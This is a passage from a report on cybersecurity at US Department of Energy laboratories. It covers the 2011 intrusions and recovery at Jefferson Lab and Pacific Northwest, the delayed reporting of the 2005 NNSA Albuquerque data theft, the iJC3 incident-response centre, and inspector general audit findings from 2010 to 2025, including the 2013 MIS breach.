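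A backup may contain the intruders' changes, because Microsoft has found that intruders often had privileged accounts for weeks, months or even years before anyone noticed. Restoring it would also bring back the weaknesses that let them in. *Active Directory Forest Recovery*, Microsoft's standard guide to recovering a failed forest, excludes forests that someone has hacked. Administrators need clean computers and new accounts for the repair work, because an intruder on an administrator's old desktop could capture the new credentials as the administrator creates them.

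Jefferson's e-mail kept working because it ran as a separate service, which let Whitney send instructions to everyone almost daily. Morris and Kowalski recommended that other laboratories also run e-mail separately. Pacific Northwest lost both e-mail and voice mail when it disconnected, and Johnson later advised organisations to exchange mobile numbers and alternative e-mail addresses in advance. However, an intruder who can still read e-mail will learn the plans sent through it. Whitney's messages gave the hour of the Windows changeover and outlined the new network, although he kept the more detailed status page accessible only on site.

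### Which services came back first

The dates in the table come mainly from Whitney's notices, including the one of 11 July, and from Route Fifty's *Energy lab still offline in wake of July 1 attack*.

| July 2011 | Jefferson | Pacific Northwest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks internet access except e-mail and limited use of the LQCD clusters | Shuts down e-mail, voice mail, SharePoint, wireless and internet access |
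| 5 | Web page for research proposals | Internal e-mail and intranet |
| 6 | Public website; guest wireless | External e-mail |
| 7 | New Windows domain | BlackBerry service |
| 11 | Webmail; remote logins due later that day | Website and internet access still down |
| 12 | Web access to approved sites only | Johnson hopes to restore the rest by the 14th |
| 15 | General web access for standard desktops | |
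| 29 | Most services; remote access to control systems still waiting | |

Jefferson restored the proposals page first because outside scientists faced a deadline, which the laboratory had already extended, for requesting time on the accelerator. It also arranged connections to banks for its business staff. People who urgently needed other data from outside downloaded it through the guest network and carried it across on portable media.

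Pacific Northwest and Jefferson each needed about two weeks to restore most of their internet access, but press reports made Jefferson's recovery look much faster. Route Fifty described Jefferson as "back online" within about a week, although most of its staff could not use the web normally until 15 July. Morris and Kowalski noticed that journalists considered a laboratory up if they could reach its website, and advised others to restore their websites quickly for public relations.

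The schedule slipped repeatedly. On 1 July, Whitney (2011), in *Network Status 7/1*, expected staff to have some way to reach the internet by 5 July. Guest wireless came up on 6 July, but ordinary office computers had no web access until 12 July, and then only to approved sites. Whitney postponed the Windows changeover twice, first for quality checks and then because of the storm. When general web access returned, he still warned staff, in a notice of 15 July, to call the helpdesk before reconnecting any Windows computer that controlled equipment and had been off the network for some time, because it would have missed the latest fixes.

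Neither laboratory has published its costs. DOE's inspector general estimated that recovery at three of four recently attacked sites cost more than $2 million in total, according to eWeek. He did not name the sites, so it is unclear whether Jefferson or Pacific Northwest was among them.

### Jefferson's accelerator network

The accelerator's computers had their own network inside the laboratory's, with its own administrators. White and Bickley explained in *Control System Segmentation* (2001) that staff had divided this network into eleven sections, called fiefdoms, to make it more reliable. Each fiefdom had its own file server and network switch, so the plant that cooled the accelerator with liquid helium could keep running if the operators' server failed.

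But the fiefdoms shared a password system. One master server held the passwords for all eleven and sent a copy to a server in each. The copies kept logins working if the master failed, but also gave an intruder more places to steal the passwords. Each user also had a single home directory, accessible from any fiefdom.

Some details may have changed by 2011, but the accelerator still used the same type of password system, NIS. McGuckin criticised it for letting users see everyone's password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an intruder can copy and try to crack elsewhere. An account for copying files between fiefdoms could also run any administrative command without a password. Someone who took over that account could probably have controlled the file servers throughout the accelerator network.

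| Part of the accelerator network | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing internet traffic | Unrestricted | Through a proxy server with a list of approved sites |
| Logins from outside | Through the laboratory's shared login server | Through a separate server and VPN, with a second factor |
| Windows desktops | Inside the network | On their own network outside it |
| Administrative commands on Linux | No password | Password required, expiring after five minutes |

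The accelerator's staff also set up read-only gateways for experimenters. They planned to use Kerberos instead of NIS to check passwords. They also planned to separate the laboratory's free-electron laser completely, because some of the work there was sensitive.

On 1 July Jefferson blocked all internet access from the accelerator network, and the staff initially planned never to restore direct connections. Anyone who needed an outside website would log in to a computer elsewhere in the laboratory and browse from there. McGuckin writes that this "quickly proved untenable" because the accelerator's computers could not get software fixes, developers could not reach the outside resources they needed to work with colleagues elsewhere, and too many existing systems depended on outside connections.

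The ban therefore blocked security fixes. The laboratory could have solved that problem with an internal server that downloaded fixes and passed them on, but the developers' needs were harder to meet. The list of approved sites was a sensible compromise, although an intruder might take over an approved site or find another way out. A laboratory that wants a stricter ban should first record what its computers connect to over several weeks of normal work.

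Jefferson had time for some trial and error because the accelerator was in a six-month construction shutdown. Under Whitney's notice of 29 July, remote access to the control systems was to be restored by the end of the shutdown, or sooner if necessary. The laboratory could not have waited that long if the accelerator had been running experiments.

McGuckin also thought that the accelerator's staff had come to rely on the central computing group for security because the accelerator was inside the laboratory's network. That left them exposed if intruders took over the central network. He advised them to set and enforce their own security policy.

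### Do boundaries need separate logins?

Morris and Kowalski concluded that separate networks had worked but needed separate Windows systems and logins too. The evidence that the networks worked comes mostly from after staff discovered the attack, when they could block the sensitive areas first and keep the clusters running. The slides do not identify any internal firewall that stopped the intruders before then.

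The case for separate logins is stronger. Intruders used stolen credentials to cross between Pacific Northwest and its partner, a different organisation, because the two shared a root domain. An enclave inside a single laboratory would be at least as exposed if it relied on the office domain. Attacks on login systems remain a problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from four other countries, describes 17 common techniques for attacking Active Directory.

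Separate logins would not have stopped the Flash attack, which needed no password. They also help little if people choose the same password for both systems, or if one technician manages both from the same office computer. Smart cards would prevent password reuse, but if both systems accept cards from one certificate authority, an intruder who controls that authority can enter both.

Separate domains can also be linked by trust, meaning that one accepts the other's logins. Microsoft advises that a new, secure domain should never trust an old one, although the old one may trust the new. By that rule, a laboratory's office domain could accept accounts from the research enclave, but the enclave should reject accounts from the office.

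The main objection to separate domains is the work involved, since each needs its own controllers and administrators, and someone has to remove departing staff from all of them. Running eleven would probably be excessive. It makes more sense to give separate logins to the few systems whose loss would do the most harm, such as a supercomputer or accelerator controls, and let the offices share one domain. For a partner organisation, the laboratory can issue individual accounts on a particular shared server, which exposes much less than a common root domain.

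One way to test an enclave's security is to create a harmless account on the office login system, add it to the groups that administrators use, and see whether the account works inside the enclave. Switching off the office system for an hour would be a poor test, because it would show only whether the enclave can run without that system. Jefferson's fiefdoms would have passed the shutdown test in 2001, since each had its own copy of the passwords.

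## Reporting a breach and warning other laboratories

On 1 July 2011 Jefferson blocked most of its remaining internet access after learning that Pacific Northwest was under attack too. A laboratory that finds an intruder should warn other laboratories, because they may be attacked next. It also has to tell the officials responsible for the department, who decide whether to send help and must inform Congress and the people whose data the intruder took. In 2005 NNSA failed to report a theft properly, so the Energy Secretary did not learn of it for months.

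### The stolen list at Albuquerque

An intruder broke into an unclassified computer at NNSA's service centre in Albuquerque and copied a file about 1,502 people. Linton Brooks, NNSA's administrator, described the file at a hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Cyber Security Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2006). Each entry had a name, a Social Security number, codes for the person's employer, and an L or Q for their security clearance level. The file seemed to be a list of people whose clearances were being updated, most of them contractors' employees.

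Brooks pointed out that the file contained no home addresses or health records. But a foreign intelligence service could find addresses elsewhere, and a list of people cleared for nuclear secrets would probably interest it more than the visitor list stolen from Oak Ridge in 2007.

The date of the theft is uncertain. Route Fifty's *Energy ups security efforts after loss of employee data* (2006) cites a newspaper report that it happened in June 2004, more than a year before anyone noticed. The Associated Press put the incident in September 2005, but that is when Brooks heard about it. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006), the department had detected the attack in mid-2005.

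| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | Intruder copies the file, according to the newspaper report |
| Mid-2005 | DOE detects the attack |
| Late September 2005 | NNSA's counterintelligence director tells Brooks |
| November 2005 | Tom Pyke becomes DOE's chief information officer; nobody tells him about the file |
| 7 June 2006 | Pyke and Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman learn of the theft |
| 9 June 2006 | House hearing; NNSA begins to notify the people on the list |
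| 20 July 2006 | Bodman apologises to them |
| 4 January 2007 | Bodman announces Brooks's resignation |

### Why nobody told the Secretary

Brooks testified that he met Bodman or the deputy secretary once or twice on an average day. Joe Barton, the committee's chairman, asked why he had never mentioned the theft. Brooks replied that the department treated successful intrusions as counterintelligence matters. DOE and NNSA each had a counterintelligence office, and each office had apparently assumed the other had told the deputy secretary. Brooks had assumed Bodman knew. Barton called this "hogwash" and urged Brooks to resign that day.

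Brooks acknowledged that Secretary Bodman and his deputy were cleared to know everything Brooks knew, so secrecy does not explain why Bodman was left uninformed. Brooks also said that Bodman had known about the intrusion but not what the intruder took. If so, the report Bodman received gave him no reason to ask about the Social Security numbers of 1,502 people.

The inspector general's staff interviewed 46 people and found nobody who remembered briefing Bodman or his deputy on the details before June 2006. They called the department's handling of the matter "largely dysfunctional" and blamed questionable judgment, confusion about who was in charge, and a failure to follow up. They said the division between DOE and NNSA had "further complicated the situation". Brooks could have overcome that division by asking Bodman about the breach at any of their meetings.

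Staff turnover made things worse. Pyke and the new director of intelligence and counterintelligence both arrived in November 2005, after the theft was discovered, and neither learned the specifics until June 2006. Pyke, who had heard about the attacks in general terms, told the committee that he did not need to know what was in a file to protect it. That is largely true of closing a security hole, but someone has to know what was in the file to work out whom to notify.

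The department was also slow to assess the damage. Pyke believed that the first written finding that the file had been taken came at about the time he was told of the theft, eight months after Brooks heard of it. Waiting for a finished assessment may delay a report far too long, so a reasonable suspicion should be enough for a laboratory to report a breach.

Brooks said there was a reason for not telling the people on the list, but he would give it only in closed session. The inspector general later recommended that DOE make sure it understood other agencies' decisions that affected its work. The recommendation suggests that an outside agency, perhaps one investigating the intrusion, had influenced the delay.

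It is also unclear which rules officials broke by staying silent. Route Fifty's *Energy data latest to be victimized* (2006) reported that federal rules required officials to notify law enforcement, the Secretary, Congress and the people affected. But Brooks testified that NNSA had no formal rule about notifying staff, and the inspector general found that the department lacked clear guidance on it.

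Bodman (2006) said in *Statement by Secretary Bodman on Receiving DOE's Inspector General's Special Inquiry Report* that he had reprimanded a senior employee, whom he did not name. CBS News reported that Brooks had received a reprimand over the theft. The inspector general held seven other senior officials partly responsible but did not name them publicly.

Bodman dismissed Brooks the following January. The Department of Energy's *NNSA Administrator to Depart* (2007) quotes Bodman citing several management problems at NNSA, most recently the theft of classified documents from Los Alamos in 2006. The Albuquerque case may have contributed to the dismissal, but it was not the only reason.

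### Two chains of command

Congress created NNSA in 1999 as a partly independent agency inside DOE. Its administrator reports to the Secretary through the deputy secretary but may set policies for NNSA unless the Secretary disapproves them. DOE's chief information officer is responsible for cybersecurity across the department, but when Barton asked whether Pyke could make Brooks do anything, Pyke said no.

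When two offices handle the same case, each may reasonably believe that the other has reported the breach. Naming one official to report it removes that ambiguity. That official can still forget or leave, so a better rule would also require a reply from the Secretary's office and treat the report as undelivered until one arrives.

Bodman did part of this by ordering NNSA's administrator to set up one system for promptly informing the Secretary, the deputy secretary and six other DOE offices, and another for notifying Congress. The government had already asked Congress to end the split between the two counterintelligence offices. A Department of Energy order (2026) covers counterintelligence at both DOE and NNSA.

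But NNSA still has its own response centre for cyber incidents. The centre responsible for a stolen file may therefore depend on who owned the computer, so a laboratory that does work for both parts of the department needs to decide in advance which centre to call.

### From CIAC to iJC3

The department's first response team was the Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC). It started at Livermore in 1989, a few months after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. CIAC published bulletins about software flaws and helped sites that reported intrusions, but it did not give sites orders.

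The team's successors were the Cyber Incident Response Capability (CIRC), the Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center (JC3) and today's Integrated Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center (iJC3). The contact email address in the Department of Energy's Office of the Chief Information Officer still begins "circ@jc3".

The written rules changed almost as often. The Department of Energy's *Incident Management (TMR-9)* (2007) appeared fifteen months after the Albuquerque inquiry, under an order that left each part of the department to write its own security plan. A manual on managing incidents followed in January 2009. *DOE O 205.1B* (2011) cancelled it in May, about six weeks before Pacific Northwest and Jefferson had to disconnect. Cancelling a manual does not remove it from a contractor's contract, so laboratories may have been following different versions of the rules that summer.

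iJC3 belongs to DOE's chief information officer and operates around the clock. According to the Department of Energy's *Integrated Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center (iJC3)*, it covers headquarters, NNSA, the laboratories and other sites, and also serves the energy industry. Its duties are in the cybersecurity order that the Department of Energy (2024) issued in April of that year.

iJC3's analysts investigate alerts from "available network sensors", intelligence about attackers, and the incident reports that sites send in. They can also look up each site's internet-facing addresses and emergency contacts in a central database. If a site lacks a sensor in the right place and doesn't report an intrusion, the analysts may have no way of knowing about it.

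Sites can send iJC3 a suspicious program to run in a sandbox, an isolated computer where analysts can safely watch what the program does. iJC3 also distributes technical warnings automatically. Federal News Network's *Energy prioritizes information sharing, AI for federated enterprise cybersecurity* (2024) describes how iJC3 passes information to the chief information officer's staff to help them detect and block intrusions.

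iJC3 can recommend defences and offer a site help with a serious incident, but the order gives it no general power to disconnect a laboratory or make it rebuild a server. The deputy secretary may direct the department to take urgent protective measures. The office that oversees each site must then make sure they happen, usually through the managing contractor.

### How a warning travels

The useful part of a warning is usually a set of indicators, which are traces that an intruder's tools leave behind. Suppose that a laboratory finds a malicious attachment. The warning could then spread as follows:

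1. The laboratory's staff record the sender's address and calculate the attachment's hash, a short string of characters that identifies the exact file. They send both to iJC3 with a copy of the file.
2. iJC3 opens the file in its sandbox and sees it contact an unfamiliar website, which gives the analysts a third indicator.
3. iJC3 sends the three indicators to other sites in a format that their security software can read.
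4. Each site blocks the indicators and searches its old logs for them. A match in last month's logs means that the intruder may already be inside.
5. A site that finds a match reports it, with any new indicators, and the process starts again.

iJC3 has a quicker way to block the website. A computer that wants to reach a site by name must first ask a server for the site's numerical address. iJC3 manages a protective version of this service, which can refuse to answer for names on a blocklist. Adding a name can protect every computer that uses the service, even if the laboratory's own staff are asleep.

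Indicators go out of date quickly. Changing one character in a file gives it a new hash, and an intruder can register a new domain name in minutes or connect to a numerical address without using a domain name. Blocking addresses would do little against QTRouter, which sent traffic through hijacked household devices. Descriptions of an intruder's methods stay useful longer. A warning that Cold River uses a mailbox rule to hide messages from the IT department would still be useful after the group changed all its addresses, but someone has to work out how to search for such rules.

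A mistaken indicator also does harm. If an intruder stored stolen files with a commercial cloud service, blocking that service's address could cut off hundreds of scientists who also use it. Laboratories therefore need to know how confident the sender is in an indicator and whether to block it or only search for it.

### Who must be told, and how fast

The 2024 order is the main rule on reporting in 2026. Fermilab includes it in its list of contract requirements, which was updated as recently as August 2026. The Department of Energy's privacy order also requires sites to report suspected as well as confirmed breaches of personal data.

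The 2024 order requires people to report some things "immediately" but sets no limit in hours for a site's incident reports. Specific deadlines come from outside DOE. CISA's federal notification guidelines give an agency one hour to report an incident, and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 gives it seven days to notify Congress of a major incident.

| Who must be told | About what | How fast |
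|---|---|---|
| iJC3 | Incidents on unclassified systems; lost or stolen equipment | Immediately for individual users; by iJC3's procedures for sites |
| NNSA's Information Assurance Response Center and the designated federal security official | Incidents on classified systems; loss of classified information | By the centre's procedures |
| CISA | Likely compromise of a federal civilian system | One hour after the agency's central security team identifies it |
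| Congress | Major incidents | Seven days after the agency has good reason to think one has occurred |
| People whose data was stolen | The theft | Without unreasonable delay |
| Other laboratories | Threat data and lessons learned | No fixed time |

The one-hour limit starts only when the department's central team identifies the incident, so a laboratory could spend a week deciding whether to call iJC3 before the hour begins.

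The duties of the contractors that manage the laboratories are also less precise than the table suggests. Their part of the order requires a system for handling and reporting incidents but leaves the details to security plans written by DOE and its offices. Outsiders generally cannot read those plans, so they cannot tell how many hours a particular laboratory has to report an incident. At the 2006 hearing, Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, said some contractors had refused to follow federal security requirements because their contracts did not mention those requirements.

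Congress might not hear within seven days about another theft like the one at Albuquerque. White House guidance has generally treated a theft of personal data as major if it affects at least 100,000 people. A list of 1,502 people is far below that, so officials would have to decide that the theft was major for another reason, such as harm to national security.

The biggest gap, in the last row, is that the order sets no deadline for sharing threat data. Laboratories must have ways to share it, and iJC3 must ensure that "timely and relevant" information circulates. A target of a few hours for sharing the first indicators, even unconfirmed ones, would be easy to measure.

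### Incidents that nobody reports

A reporting deadline doesn't help if a site never reports the attack. Friedman's staff told the committee that DOE had failed to report as many as half of all reportable attacks to law enforcement. Friedman said the problem was improving but had come up in several of his reviews. Pyke also thought the trend was good, but said he had "no idea" what the current figure was when a congressman asked him for it.

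Pyke put the number of attacks on the department at several hundred thousand a day, so some judgment about what to report is unavoidable. Friedman thought some staff believed they could fix a problem themselves or did not understand how serious it was. Pyke suspected that others feared a stigma.

Missing reports also make attack campaigns harder to recognise. If two laboratories suffer the same attack and each independently has an even chance of reporting it, the response centre hears from both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it hears about one apparently isolated incident or nothing.

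Friedman wanted DOE to cut contractors' performance fees over security problems. Such cuts give contractors a reason to improve their defences, but also a reason to hide breaches. DOE could reduce that temptation by penalising late reports more heavily than breaches, and by crediting laboratories whose warnings help others find intruders.

### Secrecy or early warning

Investigators often keep a breach quiet to avoid alerting the intruder. A warning sent to seventeen laboratories is hard to keep secret, especially if an intruder is reading the e-mail at one of them.

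Delay can harm the other laboratories, though. In 2007 intruders entered Los Alamos about a week after the first deceptive e-mail reached Oak Ridge, so there was enough time for a description of the messages to have helped. If each of the other sixteen laboratories independently had a 10 percent chance of facing the same intruder within a month, the chance that at least one would face the intruder would be about 81 percent. The risks are not independent in a coordinated campaign, but the intruder may also be working through a list of laboratories.

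A laboratory can avoid much of this conflict by sharing indicators without their history. Another laboratory can search its logs for a hash or a website without knowing who found it, what the intruder stole or whether anyone is still watching the intruder. This approach would also have helped at Sandia, where managers blocked Carpenter's evidence of thefts from other organisations. If an indicator would reveal the investigation, the laboratory can hold it back and send the rest over a channel independent of the affected network.

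The people on a stolen list are harder to warn discreetly, because news of 1,502 letters is likely to reach the press. The 2014 law lets the attorney general, the head of an intelligence agency or the secretary of homeland security delay such notices if they would disrupt an investigation, endanger national security or hamper repairs. This improves on 2005 because an identifiable official has to make the decision. It would be safer still if each delay expired after a few weeks unless that official renewed it.

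The ten-month delay in warning people about the Albuquerque breach was very hard to justify. Brooks knew of no misuse of the data, but without a warning, the people on the list could not watch for fraud or for suspicious approaches from strangers who knew about their clearances. Their employers, contractors throughout the weapons complex, also could not prepare them for deceptive e-mail.

The reasons for keeping a breach from staff or the public rarely apply to the Secretary, who can be told in person in a secure room. DOE now requires annual incident response exercises, which could test both reporting to the Secretary and warning other laboratories. The organisers could plant a harmless indicator at one laboratory, then time how long the Secretary's office takes to confirm that it has been told and how long all the other laboratories take to finish searching their logs.

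## Auditing laboratory security and getting findings fixed

An audit can reveal a weakness before an intruder uses it, but this helps only if somebody then fixes it. DOE's inspector general, who works independently of the department's managers, evaluates the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year, including years in which nobody announced a breach. Many of the same problems keep returning.

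### How the yearly evaluation works

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year, as does the similar law that replaced it in 2014. The requirement covers systems that contractors run for the Department of Energy (DOE), so the auditors can test the laboratories. They examine only unclassified systems, and another DOE office reviews the classified ones.

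DOE has nearly 100 sites and other entities, according to Federal Times (2017), so the auditors cannot test them all. For fiscal year 2024 they covered 29 locations, combining some visits with the yearly audit of the department's accounts. Because they choose systems by judgement rather than at random, their results can't give a reliable estimate for DOE as a whole.

The work at a site goes roughly as follows, though not every site gets every test:

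1. The auditors scan desktops and servers from inside and outside the network, using tools that hackers can also get. They look for missing security fixes and default passwords.
2. They send malicious input to web applications to see whether the applications accept it.
3. They check whether people have more access than they need, and whether former employees still have accounts.
4. They discuss the results with the site's staff, and drop any weakness that other defences adequately cover.
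5. They write up the rest as findings, each with one or more recommendations. The site should add these to its plan of action and milestones, a list of repairs with target dates.
6. They return in a later year to test the repair, and close the finding if it works.

A Department of Energy (DOE) order sets out how managers must respond to audits and follow up on them. Managers may reject a recommendation, but that does not close it. For fiscal year 2025, two locations rejected nine recommendations, and the DOE Office of Inspector General kept all nine open. The year before, three sites asked the auditors not to retest old findings because the fixes were unfinished.

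The auditors do not investigate whether an intruder has already used a weakness. They also withhold the sites' names, so an outsider cannot use the evaluations to compare Livermore with Oak Ridge. GAO, by contrast, named Los Alamos in its network reviews. Sometimes the auditors publish only a title, as with the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a letter to management. The evaluations also contain little about supercomputers, because most of the systems they describe are office desktops, servers, and finance or personnel applications.

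### The findings from 2010 to 2025

The table draws on the yearly evaluations, including the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cyber Security Program* (2013). The numbers under access control, patching, web applications and inventory are counts of locations with each weakness. Where the 2013 summary and the detailed text differ, the table uses the detailed text.

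| Fiscal year | Locations tested | Access control | Patching | Web applications | Inventory | Share of old findings closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 | 5 | 12 | 6 | None reported | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 2011 | 25 | 11 | 15; 46% of desktops tested | 10 | None reported | 11 of 35 (31%) |
| 2012 | 22 | 6 | 8; 58% of desktops tested | 8 | None reported | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| 2013 | 26 | 8 | 6; 41% of desktops tested | 6 | 1 | 28 of 38 (74%) |
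| 2024 | 29 | At least 4 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 19 of 63 recommendations (30%) |
| 2025 | Not public | Some financial systems; total not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The worst of the early years was 2011. Sites had corrected only 11 of the 35 weaknesses from the year before, and the total rose by 60 percent to 56. But the auditors tested 25 locations, up from 17, and the number of weaknesses per location rose by only 9 percent, from about 2.06 to 2.24. Most of the increase in the total may therefore reflect wider testing, though that is less likely to explain why sites had corrected so few of the earlier weaknesses.

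In its 2011 evaluation, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General counted four recent successful attacks and put the cost of recovering from three of them at over $2 million, an average of roughly $700,000 per site. The office did not break the figure down, so it is unclear whether the total includes the working time staff lost while offline.

The desktop percentages are not directly comparable. In 2011 and 2012 the auditors counted computers that lacked a fix more than three months old. In 2013 they counted those that lacked a fix more than 30 days old, and concentrated on users with elevated privileges. The shorter cutoff should have produced a higher figure, so the fall from 58 to 41 percent probably reflects some real improvement, unless the auditors tested better-maintained computers in 2013.

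Most individual weaknesses get fixed eventually. By the 2012 evaluation, only four of the 35 weaknesses from 2010 were still open. But in 2012 the auditors also found 22 new ones, similar in type and severity.

The closure rate has varied widely since then. It was 13 of 16 in 2017, according to Federal Times, and 27 of 35 in fiscal year 2021 (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2022). It fell to 23 of 61 the next year and rose to 45 of 73 in fiscal year 2023 (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2024), then fell to 30 percent. By 2021 the auditors were counting recommendations instead of weaknesses. One weakness can produce several recommendations, so the 123 recommendations of fiscal year 2024 are not directly comparable to the 39 weaknesses of 2013.

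Repeat findings allow a better comparison with the most recent year. They made up 43 percent of all findings in 2011, 42 percent in 2012, 26 percent in 2013 and 39 percent in 2025. The auditors did not visit the same sites each year, but these figures show little sign of lasting progress.

### The theft of July 2013

At DOE's headquarters, a database called DOEInfo held personal details of current and former employees, their dependents and contractors. Staff reached it through a web gateway, the Management Information System (MIS). In July 2013, intruders used a known flaw in the gateway to steal data on 104,179 people. The timeline comes from the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's July 2013 Cyber Security Breach* (2013).

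| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2011 and January 2012 | Intruders breach MIS twice, apparently without taking personal data |
| July 2012 | Core support ends for the software on which MIS runs |
| January 2013 | The software's maker identifies the flaw that the thieves later use |
| March 2013 | DOE buys an upgrade for about $4,200 |
| March and April 2013 | DOE's own scans find flaws in the software; nobody fixes them |
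| June 2013 | The upgrade is in testing, but causes problems with a connected system |
| 2 July | A developer reports odd log entries; an official concludes that someone is repeatedly trying to get into the server |
| 24 July | Intruders break into the server |
| 25 July | The server runs out of disk space; staff delete the largest unneeded file without investigating |
| 26 July | Intruders run more than 600 database queries and copy out the data |
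| 8 August | DOE discovers the theft and takes MIS offline |
| 18 August | MIS returns with the upgraded software, on the internal network only |

Investigating the full disk on 25 July may have been the last chance to prevent the theft. The inspector general suspected that the intruders had filled the disk while gathering data to steal. The developer reported that something was wrong, but the people responsible for the server only got it working again.

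The chief financial officer's staff ran the system's database and the chief information officer's staff ran the servers, and each office thought the other was responsible for installing fixes. The chief information officer's staff did not acknowledge that they owned MIS until January 2013. They also lacked the authority to disconnect a dangerous system from the headquarters network, because the department had put the needs of its programme offices first.

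MIS had few other protections. Anyone on the internet could reach its login page and needed only a username and password to get in, a weaker check than DOE required for reading e-mail remotely. Of the 543 database tables that the intruders took, 354 contained Social Security numbers, all unencrypted. The financial officer's staff argued that encryption would not have stopped this attack, and the inspector general accepted that they might be right. Deleting unnecessary numbers would have helped more, and DOE could probably have done this before the theft, since by late October it had archived or deleted 152 tables containing them.

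DOE first reported 53,000 victims. The inspector general's staff examined the stolen data and found up to 150,000 different nine-digit numbers that might be Social Security numbers. DOE replied that many were false matches, but raised its count to 104,179. Without that independent check, about half the victims might not have received a warning. Nartker (2014), in *No Sign of Misuse of Data Following 2013 DOE Cyber Security Breach*, reported that DOE was extending the victims' credit monitoring for another year.

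The department expected to spend $1.6 million on credit monitoring and a call centre. The inspector general estimated that time off for employees to protect their accounts could cost another $2.1 million. The total is almost 900 times the price of the upgrade. This somewhat overstates the difference, because it leaves out the labour of installing the upgrade and assumes that employees used all the time they were offered. The price did not cause the delay, since the department had bought the upgrade four months before the theft. It installed the new version within ten days of discovering the theft, which suggests that the problem with the connected system could have been solved, or tolerated, sooner.

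The inspector general had criticised DOE's slow patching in every yearly evaluation for nine years, but no public evidence shows that those evaluations tested MIS. The specific warnings came from DOE's own scans and staff. More auditing might have made little difference, because the department already knew about the flaws and had nobody clearly responsible for fixing them.

### Are the findings real risks?

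DOE's managers have usually accepted the recommendations while disputing how serious the findings were. In 2010 they told the department's Office of Inspector General not to equate scan results with risk. They said the auditors had found relatively few badly configured machines, several layers of defence protected those machines, and sites might knowingly have accepted the risk. NNSA repeated much of this in 2011 and accused the auditors of working from a checklist. It also worried that a "casual reader" might lack the knowledge to judge the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Department of Energy lax in protecting information security systems, say auditors*.

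The managers were partly right. A missing patch gives an intruder an opportunity, but another defence may still stop the attack. The auditors agreed that a flaw at one site did not necessarily endanger others. The 2011 breaches also partly support the managers' view, because the intruders at Oak Ridge and those who first entered Pacific Northwest used zero-days, so prompt patching would not have kept them out.

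The claim about a small number of machines is much weaker. In 2011, the auditors tested 6,512 desktops and found that 3,014 lacked a fix that was more than three months old. Even a small share of unpatched machines can be dangerous when an intruder can target many people. Suppose 10 percent of a laboratory's computers lack a fix, and 11 employees open an attachment that exploits the flaw, the number who opened a malicious attachment at Oak Ridge in 2007. If the unpatched computers are spread at random, the chance that at least one of the 11 employees is using one is 1 − 0.9^11, or about 69 percent.

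The argument about accepted risk does not fit the evidence well either. Accepting a risk means knowing about it and deciding to tolerate it. In many cases in 2011, sites did not know about the flaws until auditors found them, and accepted the risk only afterwards. The next year, officials told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that they had accepted many of the risks, but could not produce records of those decisions. The auditors had also already dropped many weaknesses from their findings because other defences were adequate.

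Layers of defence may fail together, as they did with MIS. The managers' case is also weaker for access control than for patching, because excessive privileges help an intruder who got in through a zero-day. The infection at Oak Ridge in 2011 spread this way. In its evaluation for fiscal year 2024, the DOE Office of Inspector General rated six sites on how well they limited and reviewed administrators' accounts and how well they prevented exfiltration. No site was rated effective in either area.

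A manager who thinks an audit finding is harmless should be able to show a record from before the audit that identifies the flaw and the defence that makes it tolerable. Testing that defence would settle the matter better than arguing about checklists.

### Why the same findings return

A site can install every missing security patch, close the finding, and fail again the next year if it hasn't changed its patching process, because software makers release new patches every month. In fiscal year 2023, the auditors found over 510 vulnerabilities from missing patches on 10 of the 15 servers they tested at one location. A year later, they found 660 on 17 of the 18 servers they tested there.

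Each contractor runs its own networks, and DOE must add new security rules to many separate contracts. In 2012, officials at one site said that the department's cybersecurity order did not apply to their contract. By fiscal year 2024, four of the six rated sites had not fully adopted a federal security standard from 2020, and 82 of their 101 systems still followed the withdrawn version. The DOE Office of Inspector General report *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), an audit by the accounting firm KPMG, still found outdated contract terms and no complete department-wide inventory of information systems.

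The same inspector general's office rated a smaller organisation's cybersecurity programme as effective in *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2025* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026). The commission is a single agency, so it does not have to coordinate dozens of contractor-run sites.

**Local decisions.** Sites decide which repairs can wait, and some of their rules make delays easy. At two locations, the deadline for a repair ran from the day staff discovered the flaw, not the day the fix came out, so a site could gain time by scanning less often. Headquarters may not know which repairs a site has postponed. In 2013, 22 of the previous year's 38 weaknesses were missing from the repair plans that sites sent to DOE's chief information officer. The proportion missing had risen for two years in a row.

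Sites keep running software that its makers no longer fix, often because other programs depend on it. At one location in fiscal year 2024, 58 of 62 workstations had unsupported software with serious flaws. Another site began to renew the security approval of an old system in 2017 but did not finish, partly because it planned to retire the system. The system was still running years later, with many of its weaknesses uncorrected. A planned retirement justifies skipping an expensive upgrade only if the site sets a date and disconnects the system on that date.

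**Unclear responsibility.** More than ten years after the MIS theft, the auditors found another location where two organisations each thought fixing certain workstations was not its job. MeriTalk reports that in December 2025 the inspector general was still calling for clearer lines of authority.

Managers accepted 75 of the 79 new recommendations in fiscal year 2024, but accepting one is easy. In 2010, 12 percent of the unfinished steps in the repair plans were past their target dates. By 2013, 51 percent were, and 133 steps were at least a year late. DOE can cut a contractor's performance fee, but the inspector general can only recommend repairs. A site that postpones a repair may therefore face no consequence until an intruder finds the flaw.

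Site officials told the auditors that they lacked money and staff, and in 2010, 71 of the planned repair steps had no funding listed. Fixes can also interrupt experiments or break scientific software. But a shortage of money does not explain why sites leave weaknesses out of their repair plans, since a complete plan would help them argue for more funding.

### How to judge an audit

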